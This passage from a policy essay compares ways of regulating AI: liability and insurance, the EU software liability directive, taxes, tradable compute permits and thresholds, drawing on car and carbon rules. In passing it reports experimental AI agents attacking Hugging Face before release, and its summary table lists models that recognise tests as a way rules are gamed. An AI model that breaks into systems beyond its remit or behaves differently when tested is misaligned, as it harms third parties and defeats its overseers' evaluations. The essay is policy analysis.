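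The Hugging Face attack is the kind of case Weil has in mind. But a $900 million award would be 900 times the damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. The award also depends on the 1-in-1,000 figure. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the award should be $90 million, and nobody knows how to tell which chance is right.

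### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay damages. Insurers could also charge careful developers less, and would have a reason to check how careful they are. The insurance has to be compulsory because the company in the example would not choose to buy it. A policy covering the full $100 billion would cost at least $100 million a year and reduce the company's expected losses by only $10 million.

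One model for AI liability is the American system of nuclear insurance, which requires the owner of each reactor to carry about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, all the reactor owners contribute to a pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to report a rival's dangerous test, although $16 billion would still fall far short of covering $100 billion in damage.

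Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. They set premiums from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Many claims could also arrive at once, because thousands of customers may rely on the same flawed model. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. A government that made AI insurance compulsory might have to provide some of the cover itself, which would leave taxpayers with that part of the risk.

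*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a refundable deposit as another possibility. A developer would pay it before releasing a model and get it back with interest after some years without a safety problem. The deposit ensures that a victim can collect at least that amount even if the company has gone bankrupt, but it does not raise the maximum the company can lose.

Dean Ball has proposed that private bodies certify AI companies' safety, and that certified companies gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification. But victims of misuse would lose the right to sue those companies, so safety would depend heavily on how strict the certifiers were, and the companies would probably be paying them.

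### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU has made it easier for individuals to sue over software. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software counted.

The liability is strict, so a person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. This could be very hard to show for a model with billions of parameters, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity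 makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

Under the new directive, people can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The old directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products at no less than €70 million. The new one removes that option, which matters if a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to a million people. It does not require developers to carry insurance, so a small company can still run out of money before paying all its claims.

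The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim, data used for professional purposes is not covered, and OpenAI had not put the experimental models on the market. Developers of free open-source software are exempt if they do not supply it commercially. A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may work well for a new kind of model behaviour, except where a member state has removed it. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help victims sue over careless use of AI, but dropped it in 2025.

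### A tax when developers and regulators disagree

A Pigouvian tax charges a company for the harm its activity does to others. The government can collect it after the damage, like liability, or in advance, based on the damage it expects. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, studied both versions in a model with one developer, many households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on a limited group. In the second, after seeing what happened, it decides whether to sell the product to everyone.

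A tax on actual damage works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but fails when the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a licence sells for $100, and the product either does $300 of harm per user to other people or does none. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 1 in 2, so it expects $150 of damage per user. The developer thinks the chance is 1 in 10, so it expects to pay $30 in tax and keep $70. It therefore releases the product at once. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $50 on every licence.

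An upfront tax avoids this problem at the point of release. If the regulator charges its own estimate of $150, the developer cannot make money and holds the product back. The problem remains for the test that shows the developer whether the product is harmless. If a million people would buy the product, a good result is worth $100 million. The regulator values the test at half of that, or $50 million. The developer is 90 per cent sure of a good result and values the test at $90 million, so it wants to test on more people than the regulator would allow.

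The regulator could raise the tax on testing to correct for this, but the right amount depends on how optimistic the developer is. Only the developer knows that, and it would pay less tax if it pretended to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that no ordinary tax on licences would lead to tests of the right size.

Under a simpler rule, the regulator either approves the product straight away or limits how many people may test it, and after the test either approves it or orders its withdrawal. The regulator needs its own view of the risk but does not need to know the developer's. The rule also works when the developer could not pay for the damage, because it does not rely on making the developer pay.

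This resembles California's staged permits for driverless cars. Taxes can also work in the model, though they then act much like permits. In the second period, the best tax gives the right answer, but it is either zero or the whole price of the licence, so it works as an approval or a ban. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that jumped sharply when the developer chose the wrong number of users could match their rule in both periods. Such a tax would in effect be a limit on users.

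The model uses society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares, to evaluate every policy. If the developer's estimate is right instead, the rule delays a good product for nothing. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw a product after the test, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before they had any customers. Developers of the most advanced AI models would therefore need the first stage of approval before running their own tests.

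### Whether dearer computing makes AI safer

A tax on computing would reach development inside the company. Whether it would make developers more careful is less obvious. In a model of rival developers who divide their spending between safety and performance, a higher price for computing increases safety only if performance scales faster than safety. (This is the result when the rivals are alike.)

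Suppose a tax halves the computing that each developer can afford. If that cuts performance by half and the value of safety work by a quarter, the loss in performance outweighs the loss in safety, and the tax makes a disaster less likely. If it cuts the value of safety work by more than it cuts performance, perhaps because safety work needs large experiments on the most advanced models, the tax makes a disaster more likely. There is no good measurement of which case is closer to the truth.

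Subsidies have the same problem in this model. A large enough subsidy to one developer can cut the chance of disaster to any level the government chooses. But subsidising a developer only slightly more careful than its rivals often reduces safety, while subsidising a much more careful one usually improves it.

Most proposed taxes on AI have other aims. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a tax on the tokens that AI companies bill for, to replace the income taxes that governments would lose if AI took over people's jobs. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill. Countries would collect it where people use the model, so a country without AI companies would also get revenue. Cloud companies would check the token counts, because a developer could misreport them.

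A token tax is a poor proxy for danger. Suppose a criminal's agents use 100 million tokens to break into a hospital, at $10 per million. A 10 per cent tax would come to $100, the same as for a publisher that uses as many tokens to translate novels. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computing operations partly because it would discourage innovation less. It applies to sales to final users, so it does not cover training or testing and would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines would also be hard to tax, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research.

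Other taxes apply to electricity use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' power use, according to Faivre and Cen. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to reduce emissions with a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. With cooling, an H100 chip draws about a kilowatt, so the tax would add about 5 cents to an hour of computing that rents for around $2. That might pay for some of the damage from power stations, but it would not deter anyone from training a dangerous model. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax would also penalise data centres that run on clean power.

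Faivre and Cen argue that taxes can pay for oversight as well as change behaviour. Funding oversight may be the best safety argument for a small tax on AI, because a regulator with 36 staff cannot test many models. They also note that the US Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 of its 100 votes. They consider taxes unsuitable for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, since paying a fee should not entitle a company to violate people's rights.

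### Permits for training runs

Christoph makes the proposal closest to a carbon market in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of what the models can do to decide which training runs are "high-stakes", and would limit the total computing for them. Developers would need tradable permits for their share. Christoph proposes enforcing the limit with random audits and rising penalties, and spending part of the revenue from permit auctions on helping poorer countries audit AI.

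Independent evaluators would also give each developer a risk multiplier. Suppose one permit covers 10^25 FLOP and costs $10 million, and two developers each plan a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer with strong safeguards gets a multiplier of 0.5 and needs 10 permits, for $100 million. A developer with weak safeguards gets a multiplier of 2 and needs 40, for $400 million. The second developer can therefore save money by matching the first's safeguards if doing so costs less than $300 million.

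The multiplier gives developers a better incentive than a flat tax on computing, because a developer can reduce its bill without shrinking its model. But it also makes the multiplier more important than the amount of computing. With 100 permits on the market, developers could use 10^27 FLOP if every multiplier were 1, and twice as much if every multiplier were 0.5. Evaluators would have to set the multiplier before the model exists, so they would have to base it on the developer's plans and previous models.

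Christoph compares the multipliers to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those rules required American banks to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities with the top credit rating. Banks bought many of these securities, and the ratings turned out to be wrong. AI developers would have a similar reason to look for lenient evaluators.

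Christoph warns that "Compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer among several, alongside evaluations and incident reports. Christoph also warns that developers might split a large run into pieces to stay below the threshold, and that the monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. These warnings are fair, but Christoph is too confident about carbon markets. The article credits them with solving the incentive problem, although the carbon price caused only part of the fall in EU emissions that it cites.

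Trading also suits computing less well than carbon, because the size of a single training run matters. If ten developers each use 10 permits, they train ten models at 10^26 FLOP. If one of them buys all 100, it can train one model at 10^27 FLOP, which is probably more dangerous than any of the ten. Requiring more permits per FLOP for larger runs would reduce this risk, as would a separate limit on the size of each run.

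The regulator would also have to cut the number of permits quickly. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same 100 permits would allow nine times as much effective computing after two years. The EU's carbon cap, by comparison, shrinks by only a few per cent a year.

Bornstein and Bedi's own cap-and-trade scheme aims instead to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. It would limit the computing that companies use to run their models and reward those that use less for the same output. They point to DeepSeek as evidence that a shortage of chips pushes developers towards efficient methods. The scheme could well save energy, but more efficient methods also make it easier for a small developer to build and run a model with dangerous abilities.

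## What the cases share and where the comparison with cars fails

The nine cases cover rules on engines, fuel, chips, test scores, crashes and lawsuits. Where a rule is new or only proposed, the table lists ways people could get round it.

| Case | What the rule regulates | How closely that tracks the harm | What people switch to | How people game it | Has the rule lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
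| British petrol-car ban | Engine type | Fairly closely | Hybrids | Plug-in hybrids that nobody plugs in | Governments have moved the date three times |
| EU 2035 limit for new cars | Average CO2 in an official test | Closely for petrol cars, badly for plug-in hybrids | Battery cars, plug-in hybrids | Cars that do well only in the test | In force, but a parliamentary committee wants to weaken it |
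| Carbon prices and caps | Carbon in fuel, or tonnes emitted | Almost exactly | Cleaner power and equipment | Governments issued too many permits at first | EU market since 2005, but Canada dropped its household charge |
| EU AI Act threshold | Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Small models trained on the answers of large ones | Undercounting, or stopping just short of the line | Unchanged, under review |
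| American chip bans | Chip speed and density | Loosely | Slower chips, rented chips, Chinese chips | Chips designed to fit the limits, smuggling | Tightened in 2023, loosened in 2026 |
| Bans on superintelligence, limits on compute | Abilities, size of training runs, share of computing spent on research | Nobody knows yet | Smaller models, developers abroad | Hidden chips, research by outside firms | Proposals only |
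| AI companies' capability thresholds | Tested or expected ability | Better than compute | Rivals with weaker safeguards | Models that recognise tests | Companies rewrite them often |
| Driverless-car crash records | Crashes and injuries | Directly | Human drivers | False or incomplete reports | In force since 2021 |
| Liability, taxes and permits for AI | Damage, tokens or compute | Directly for liability, loosely for the rest | Downloaded models, lenient evaluators | Companies too poor to pay | Liability is old, most taxes and permits are proposals |

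### The nearest legal replacement

People usually moved to the legal option most like the one they had lost. In Smith's model of the British ban, buyers choose hybrids. Nvidia reduced its chips' performance until they just met the American limits.

The effect of a rule depends on how much less harm the replacement does. Emissions per new car fall by about 30 per cent in the British model, because hybrids burn less petrol than the cars they replace. If a compute rule led a developer to replace a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP with a distilled one that took 10^24 and was just as good at hacking, the regulated quantity, training compute, would fall by 95 per cent without reducing the danger.

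The purpose of an outcome-based rule is to encourage substitution. A carbon price is meant to make power companies replace coal with any cleaner fuel they choose. Substitution becomes a problem when the replacement improves the measurement much more than it reduces the harm, as plug-in hybrids do.

Companies gamed measured results about as readily as technical definitions. Results were hardest to game when someone other than the regulated company also recorded them. An oil company's customers know how much fuel they bought, and police and hospitals know about many of Waymo's crashes. By contrast, AI developers run most of the tests on their own models and choose what to publish.

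Sometimes nobody can measure the harm. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* gives the example of pollution seeping into the ground from an open-pit mine. Measuring the seepage may be impossible, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Counting the chips in a data centre is a similar check, but a low chip count does less to make AI safe than the mine's equipment does to prevent seepage.

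### Limits of zero, and rules that politicians reverse

An outcome-based rule loses its cost advantage as the target approaches zero. In the earlier example, two firms each emit 20 tonnes, and one can cut emissions for €20 a tonne while the other pays €100.

| Total cut | Cost if both cut equally | Cheapest way to do it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 tonnes | €1,200 | €400 | 67% |
| 30 of 40 tonnes | €1,800 | €1,400 | 22% |
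| All 40 tonnes | €2,400 | €2,400 | None |

When both firms must stop emitting, neither has a spare permit to sell, so the EU's 100 per cent cut for 2035 works as a ban on petrol cars even though it does not mention engines. A capability threshold would likewise become a ban if it required safeguards that nobody knows how to build.

Politicians have delayed or dropped both kinds of rule. In September 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, moved the petrol-car ban from 2030 to 2035 to spare households the cost (Cebr, 2023). The date has since returned to 2030. Canada dropped its carbon charge on household fuel in April 2025 and suspended its electric-car mandate five months later. The EU's carbon market has lasted longest, even though its price once fell to zero. Governments earn money from auctioning its permits, which may have helped it last, but Canada dropped its charge even though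 most of the revenue went back to voters.

Policy reversals could do more lasting damage in AI than in car regulation. A government that suspends a car rule for five years loses five years of emission cuts and can then start again. If a government suspends an AI rule and a developer publishes a dangerous model in the meantime, bringing back the rule does not remove the copies that people have downloaded.

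### Compute drifts away from danger

Burning a litre of petrol will release as much carbon dioxide in 2035 as it did when the first emissions rules appeared, but the relationship between compute and what a model can do is not stable.

Christoph writes that AI has "an even better measuring stick" than carbon, since cloud companies already meter, log and bill computing. Computing can be counted precisely, but the count is a poor measure of danger if the danger per operation keeps changing. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The table applies three rates of decline to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

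| Years from now | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the slowest rate, the compute needed to train a model with this ability falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over two years. At the fastest, it does so in about seven months, and after three years the 16 unmonitored chips that the draft international agreement would allow could train such a model in less than a day. A 60-fold pace seems unlikely to last that long, but a regulator cannot plan next year's threshold without knowing whether to divide this year's by 3 or 60. *The Closing Window* concludes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous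 model.

Ansari compared existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on how much computing a model uses to answer, so none accounts for this part of the drift either.

A ban on an AI ability also becomes harder to enforce over time, because the ability gets cheaper to develop while the ban is in force. A ban on petrol cars is easier to maintain, since an inspector in 2040 will still recognise a petrol engine and carmakers will have had little reason to make petrol cars cheaper. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof discusses the resulting "overhang", the gap between what developers may build and what they could build. As this gap grows, more people become able to break the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. If the government lifts the limit after six months, developers quickly make up much of the lost ground,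 with better chips and methods than they had before.

A limit that lasts for years might produce a smaller overhang than this suggests. felipecalerof notes that chipmakers learn by producing in volume, so weaker demand would slow their progress too. It is unclear how much, because chipmakers would still have customers running existing models.

### Harms without a common unit

The harms of AI have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Faivre and Cen list higher water and electricity prices, lost jobs, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, weaker computer security and catastrophic risk. Some of these are externalities and some may not be, and no price per operation could represent them all.

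felipecalerof rejects a simple carbon-style market for this reason, since an operation used at a leading AI company is not interchangeable with one used at a start-up. Suppose a weather service sells permits for 10^25 FLOP to a company that trains hacking agents. Total computing stays within the cap, but the danger rises. A regulator would therefore have to set separate limits for separate harms. The revoked American executive order began to do this, with a much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

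A single kind of AI harm can have a good unit of measurement. A regulator could set a limit or a charge for driverless cars based on injuries per million miles, much as regulators do for emissions.

### Damage that adds up and damage that is final

A country that emits 10 million tonnes too much carbon dioxide this year can undo most of the damage by emitting 10 million tonnes less next year. Learning by trial and error is therefore tolerable, as when the EU issued too many emissions permits in 2005.

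Most AI harms so far are like this, or at least leave time to respond. Regulators can learn from crashes, fraud and break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face, and then tighten the rules. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to correct the rule. The comparison with cars is therefore quite good for the everyday harms of AI and poor for the ones that motivate a ban on superintelligence. (Climate change may have abrupt thresholds too, so the difference is one of degree.)

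### Tests that mean less

Cars, unlike AI models, do not learn to recognise a test, and they are also easier to test. An emissions test measures one thing over a fixed driving pattern, and another laboratory can reproduce the result. Wang and colleagues argue that tests of general-purpose AI lack all three advantages. The model has no single task, people can ask it anything, and its performance changes with the wording of the request and with any later training. They criticise California's vetoed SB 1047 because it would have asked developers to judge before release whether a model could enable critical harm, without knowing how people would use it.

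Their objection is strongest for harms that depend on setting, such as unfair hiring. It is weaker for hacking or weapons design, where the question is whether a model can do the task at all. OpenAI did not need to know who Astra's users would be to establish that it could break into a well-protected browser.

### The missing electric car

In the American model of a petrol-car ban, the cost depended most on whether drivers would accept electric cars instead. For AI, whether a substitute is available depends on how widely the rule applies.

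Customers who lose access to one company's best model can switch to a rival's the same day, so a rule that binds only one developer or one country may send them to a company with weaker safeguards. If the rule binds every developer, they would have to make do with older and specialised models, which are good enough for drafting letters but not for the hardest research. They would then be like American drivers before 2014, whose reluctance to give up petrol cars implied that a badly chosen ban would cost more than $1.2 trillion.

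Governments made the switch to electric cars easier by paying for batteries and chargers. They could similarly pay for research on AI systems that match today's strongest models and are easier to control. But battery prices had been falling for decades before anyone proposed a ban, and there is no comparable record of progress on safer AI.

### When a limit on quantity beats a price

Weitzman's rule favours a fixed quantity when the damage from one more unit rises faster than the cost of avoiding it. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. Ordering airlines to supply them wastes money, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might attract too few planes, which would be a disaster. If AI becomes catastrophic beyond some level of ability, a limit has the same advantage over a tax.

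The number of firms matters too. Weitzman extends the formula to several producers and compares one price for all of them with a separate fixed quantity for each. The advantage of the price becomes

Δ = σ² × (c − b × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)) / (2c²)

As before, b is how steeply damage rises, c is how steeply costs rise, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about a firm's costs. There are n similar firms, and ρ is the correlation between their costs, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together.

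In the carbon example with steeply rising damage, b was 6, c was 2 and σ² was 400, and a fixed quantity beat a price by €200 million. With ten firms whose costs are unrelated, the price wins by €70 million, because one firm's surprises tend to cancel another's and the price shifts the work to whichever firms can do it cheaply. With a correlation of 0.8, the fixed quantities win again, by €146 million. The leading AI developers are few, buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably do move together. That strengthens the case for a limit, provided the damage really is steep. (If firms can trade their quotas, the quantity rule recovers some of the advantage of a price.)

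*Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) compared the best carbon tax with the best emissions limit in a model of the world economy, to test how much the choice between them matters when damage is catastrophic. When damage rose with the square of warming, the tax produced a net gain of $138 billion and the limit only $20 billion. In another version, warming of up to three degrees did little harm and warming of more than four destroyed the economy. Both policies then produced gains of more than $34 trillion, and the limit's gain was larger by about $600 billion, or less than 2 per cent. Across all the versions, the limit never did more than 10 per cent better than the tax.

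Pizer gives two reasons for this small difference. First, almost any policy that prevents a catastrophe has very large benefits. Second, an emissions limit does not control temperature directly, so the government must set it very low to be safe, much as it would have to set a tax very high. The limit's advantage also shrinks if nobody knows where the danger begins.

Both problems are worse for AI. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and a government caps training runs at half that, 5 × 10^26. A developer whose methods are three times as efficient can legally reach the equivalent of 1.5 × 10^27. To allow for a developer with methods ten times as efficient, the cap has to be below 10^26, which blocks many harmless models. This also assumes that officials know how much compute the ability takes, which they do not. The essay Keep the Future Human, which argues for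 a hard cap on compute because compute is much easier to control than abilities, admits that the cap might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

The risk of sudden damage therefore supports a limit, but it has to be on the right quantity. felipecalerof argues that the final training run accounts for only about a tenth of the computing that a company spends on research and development, a figure based mostly on one company in one year. If only training runs were capped, companies could still use the other nine-tenths to find better methods. felipecalerof proposes capping each company's total research computing, taxing it progressively below the cap, and limiting individual runs as a backstop. California's SB 27 also targets research computing, but as a share of a company's total computing. Companies could evade either version by labelling research computing as computing used to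 serve customers.

Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, traces economists' preference for carbon taxes over permits to Weitzman's comparison of slopes. Climate economists have spent decades estimating those slopes, but nobody has credibly estimated b or c for AI. For AI, the comparison can therefore show what the two sides disagree about but cannot settle the argument. Weitzman thought that planners unsure of both slopes would often choose quantities, to avoid "very bad planning mistakes".

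### The case for technology-neutral AI rules

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives the fullest recent argument against regulating AI models by their technical features. A program that screens job applicants has one purpose, so a law can require it to be fair. A general-purpose model can screen applicants, write children's stories and check computer code, and each use raises different worries. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size. Wang and colleagues therefore expect rules on the models themselves to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

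Such rules also encourage what the law professor Dan Burk calls "perverse innovations", products that comply with a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Wang and colleagues cite the seed producers' switch to radiation as an example, and Nvidia's H800 chip is another.

They would regulate uses and consequences instead, and for the most dangerous uses they suggest looking at every step that leads to harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to turn an idea into a genetic sequence, then into a living organism, then into a quantity large enough to spread. Several of these steps need materials or laboratories that governments can control. A rule that makes suppliers check orders for dangerous genetic material applies whether the buyer used a large model, a small one or a textbook.

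This argument is strong where causing harm requires physical steps, but it helps much less with hacking, which needs only a computer. Wang and colleagues point out that AI could weaken the chain, for example by finding a way to make a weapon from uncontrolled materials.

Liability is another technology-neutral tool. Weil argues that it directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks they do not pay for. He disputes the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. But even his approach needs punitive damages to cover harms too large for a company to compensate.

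The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues accept technical proxies as a last resort and name AI-assisted pandemics as a possible case. They also suggest requiring image generators to block fake intimate pictures of real people, since these spread too quickly for later punishment to help. The two camps still disagree about how many AI risks qualify for the exception.

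### The reply that nobody can measure the risk yet

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still ask what regulators should measure until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that, until then, compute and cost thresholds "may be the only tenable proxy available".

Their argument rests on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Poor knowledge of the risks can justify delaying a substantive rule, which might forbid something harmless, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, documentation and incident reports produce the missing knowledge. If a compute threshold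 makes the wrong company register its model, the result is some unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies publish what suits them. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and the successes had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. A craft with a one-in-four chance of failing on each flight would still have a 7.5 per cent chance of nine successes in a row.

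*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* shows why regulators so often base thresholds on compute. Bommasani and colleagues compare four possible measures, looking at when each number becomes available and whether outsiders can check it.

| Threshold based on | Example | When regulators can know it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Usually |
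| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | If they can monitor the data centre |
| The model | Score on a hacking test | After training | If they can repeat the test |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Hard for downloaded models |

The measures closest to actual harm become available last, so a duty to protect a model from theft during training, for example, cannot depend on how many people use it a year later. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easily applied first filter and should not be used alone. They consider tests and observed impact promising but not yet practical. They also advise against general measures of company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies partly avoids this objection by counting spending on AI research.

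The filter does not determine who may use a dangerous ability once a model has it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises both compute and capability thresholds for focusing on what developers should do while giving little guidance on who should get access. OpenAI chose on its own to reserve Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group.

The reply by Casper and colleagues works well for the EU's threshold and California's SB 53, which mostly require developers to test, document and report. It gives much less support to a cap at 10^24 FLOP, which is a substantive rule of the strictest kind. Supporters of the cap need a separate argument that the first failure could be too severe to recover from.

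It also assumes that process rules produce evidence and that somebody reads it. When Casper and colleagues compared seven governments in February 2025, only the EU had a law requiring developers to report serious incidents. California and New York have since passed their own. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule can fail if companies decide whether it applies to them, as happened with an earlier New York law on AI that met widespread non-compliance. The European Commission's evaluation unit, with 36 staff, cannot study every report in depth. If agencies never learn to evaluate the models, a threshold meant to be temporary will stay in use even as it becomes a worse measure of the danger.
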